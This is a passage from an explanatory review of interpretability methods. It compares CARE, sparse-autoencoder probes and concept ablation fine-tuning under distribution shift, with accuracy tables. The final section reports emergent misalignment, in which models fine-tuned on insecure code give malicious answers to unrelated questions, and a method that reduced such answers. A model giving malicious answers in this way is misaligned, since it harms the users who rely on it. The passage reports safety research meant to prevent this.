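where b is a constant. When the environment is unknown, the user drops the residual and uses the shared direction alone.

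Training minimizes a joint loss on this score. An optional signal loss makes each residual predict the label by itself, so that it doesn't become useless. Another option is a penalty on the shared direction for behaving differently across environments, of which Karlekar and colleagues tried three kinds:

- the variance of the losses in the different environments
- the squared-slope penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM)
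- the gap between the worst environment's loss and the average, inspired by Group DRO

If the losses in two environments are 0.2 and 0.6, the variance penalty is 0.04 and the worst-case gap is 0.2.

For grammatical number, the environments were simple subjects, such as "The grandfather", and subjects with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". Subject type matched number in 95% of training examples and 5% of test examples. For toxicity, the environments were the groups of people the statements were about. In training, 65% of the statements concerned LGBTQ people and 5% concerned each of seven other groups. In testing, each of those seven was the most common group in turn. The table gives accuracy after these shifts, and its middle column shows the best result from three methods that use environment labels to find a single direction.

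| Task and model | Difference in means | Logistic regression | Best single-direction method for shift | CARE, shared only | CARE, shared and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 layer 10 | 6.0% | 19.2% | 22.3% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Number, GPT-2 layer 11 | 6.0% | 31.3% | 41.5% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Number, Gemma 2B | 6.0% | 9.2% | 10.9% | 68.5% | 12.8% |
| Number, Ministral 3B | 6.0% | 7.2% | 9.2% | 79.4% | 6.1% |
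| Toxicity, GPT-2 layer 9 | 58.3% | 61.0% | 58.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Toxicity, GPT-2 layer 11 | 52.7% | 61.1% | 57.7% | 68.4% | 68.5% |
| Toxicity, Ministral 3B | 69.4% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 73.2% |

For grammatical number, every method scored at least 89% on sentences with the same correlation as in training. When the correlation was reversed, the older methods mostly did far worse than guessing, as the colour rule did on Colored MNIST, while CARE's shared direction remained fairly accurate. The improvement on toxicity was smaller, and on GPT-2's layer 9 the shared direction barely beat logistic regression. The shared direction also had the highest average accuracy on five groups of people missing from training, and was the best method in 11 of 15 comparisons.

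The residuals are harder to interpret. They helped on GPT-2, but on Gemma and Ministral they lowered accuracy on grammatical number almost to the level of a rule that follows sentence type. This is probably because 95% of the training examples in each environment have the same label. A residual can then lower the loss by pushing every example from its environment towards that label, which reintroduces the shortcut.

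The main lesson is that a concept can have different encodings in different contexts, and the clearest support comes from an artificial test. Karlekar and colleagues planted known concept directions in real GPT-2 activations. When both environments shared one direction, logistic regression was 99.7% accurate and CARE had no advantage. When the environments had conflicting directions, logistic regression was 54.1% accurate, the best single-direction method 57.7%, and CARE with residuals and the variance penalty 96.4%. One invariant direction can therefore miss most of a concept, though the artificial test can't show how often this happens with real concepts.

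Successful steering is poor evidence that a direction measures a concept accurately. To test steering, the researchers altered the activation and then divided the probability of the original continuation, such as "is", by that of its opposite, such as "are". A ratio below 1 means that the alteration succeeded. In the reversed test on GPT-2's layer 10, the difference-in-means direction had a ratio of 0.31 even though it classified only 6% of subjects correctly. CARE with residuals had a ratio of 3.71, so it failed to reverse the model's preference. On Ministral, CARE's shared direction did best, at 0.17.

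Two of the invariance penalties raised the shared direction's accuracy, and one lowered it. Averaged over ten combinations of task, model and layer, three of them from a safety task about refusing requests, accuracy was 84.5% with no penalty, about 88% with the variance penalty, about 89% with the worst-case gap penalty and about 71% with the IRM penalty. One possible reason for the IRM result is that CARE fixes the length of the shared direction, so even a good direction is penalised if its scale is wrong. Training can then avoid the penalty by turning towards a less informative direction.

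CARE's success may not come from knowing the environments. In another test on grammatical number, Karlekar and colleagues flipped a growing share of the environment labels. With half of them flipped, the labels contained no information about sentence type, but the shared direction's accuracy in the reversed test fell only from 77.6% to 75.0% on Ministral and rose from 83.5% to 88.0% on GPT-2. They take this as a sign that the shared direction is stable. But it also means that CARE kept most of its advantage over logistic regression without any usable information about context.

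The advantage might instead come from fixing the directions' lengths, or from giving the shortcut a separate direction. The concept labels can't be the cause, because every method had the same ones. Fitting the shared direction before the residuals didn't work, so learning them together seems to matter. To find the cause, one could start from logistic regression and add CARE's other features one at a time, using random environment labels in every model.

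### Features from sparse autoencoders

All these directions require examples labelled with the concept. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it. If the features are the model's concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should transfer better than one fitted to raw activations, because the latter can use any accidental pattern.

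*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on eight tasks with shifted inputs, such as text in a different language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers built on autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. The features didn't help in this comparison, which was fair because both methods had the same labels.

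One cause was irrelevant features. The eight features selected for detecting the phrase "living room" included one for mentions of living rooms but also one for materials used in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance from their descriptions. Using only the top-ranked one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that a third task needed all eight features, so pruning isn't a general remedy.

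In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract concept, whether a question is answerable. They selected features of the language model Gemma 2 that predicted answerability in one collection of passages and questions, then tested them on other collections. Near the end of the network, the best features predicted answerability correctly about 80% of the time on the original collection, compared with about 90% for a linear classifier on the activations.

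Results on other data varied widely. Several features and the linear classifier did well at telling solvable equations from those with an unknown variable. A few features also worked on questions about a named person's age, which require telling celebrities from other people, but the linear classifier did badly. On another set of yes-or-no questions, the features mostly failed.

The autoencoder did contain good features for some of the difficult datasets, but they weren't the ones that predicted best on the original data. The search had the same weakness as ordinary training, because it kept whatever predicted best in one environment. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original data but not elsewhere. Searching across several environments, as invariant causal prediction does with ordinary variables, might find better features.

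The autoencoder's training data also matter. Lee and colleagues cite researchers who used chat-formatted text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. A feature's name is based on the texts someone looked at when naming it, so the feature may behave differently on other texts.

### Removing unwanted concepts during training

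Autoencoder features can still be useful for finding what a model should not learn. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) addresses emergent misalignment, in which language models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training examples fit both "write this kind of code" and "be harmful", so this is another case of a concept with several possible extensions.

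The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that were relevant to the fine-tuning, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They inspected the texts that activated each direction and chose the ones that seemed to represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they then removed these directions from every activation:

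h′ = h − Σⱼ (vⱼ·h)vⱼ

The vⱼ are the unwanted directions, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If h is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the rest of the network receives (0, 4). Because the projection deletes the unwanted concept, strengthening it can't reduce the training loss, so training has to fit the examples another way. Casademunt and colleagues reported that this method led to about a tenth as many misaligned answers as ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of performance on the training task. They also applied it to two other fine-tuning tasks.

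The method needs no new training examples, from the new conditions or elsewhere, so extra data can't explain the result. It does need extra supervision, because someone has to recognize the unwanted concepts, as when a person deletes "lake" from a bottleneck model's list. Removing any directions from the activations limits how much a network can change, and that alone might reduce side effects. To test whether the choice of concepts matters, the control is to remove an equal number of random directions, or of directions with harmless meanings.

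Concept ablation requires less of a concept than the other methods in one respect, because the direction has to represent the unwanted concept only on the fine-tuning data, where researchers can inspect it, and not in every environment where the model will later be used. Fine-tuning can still teach the model to rely on an unwanted concept if researchers overlook it or if the model can express it through other directions.
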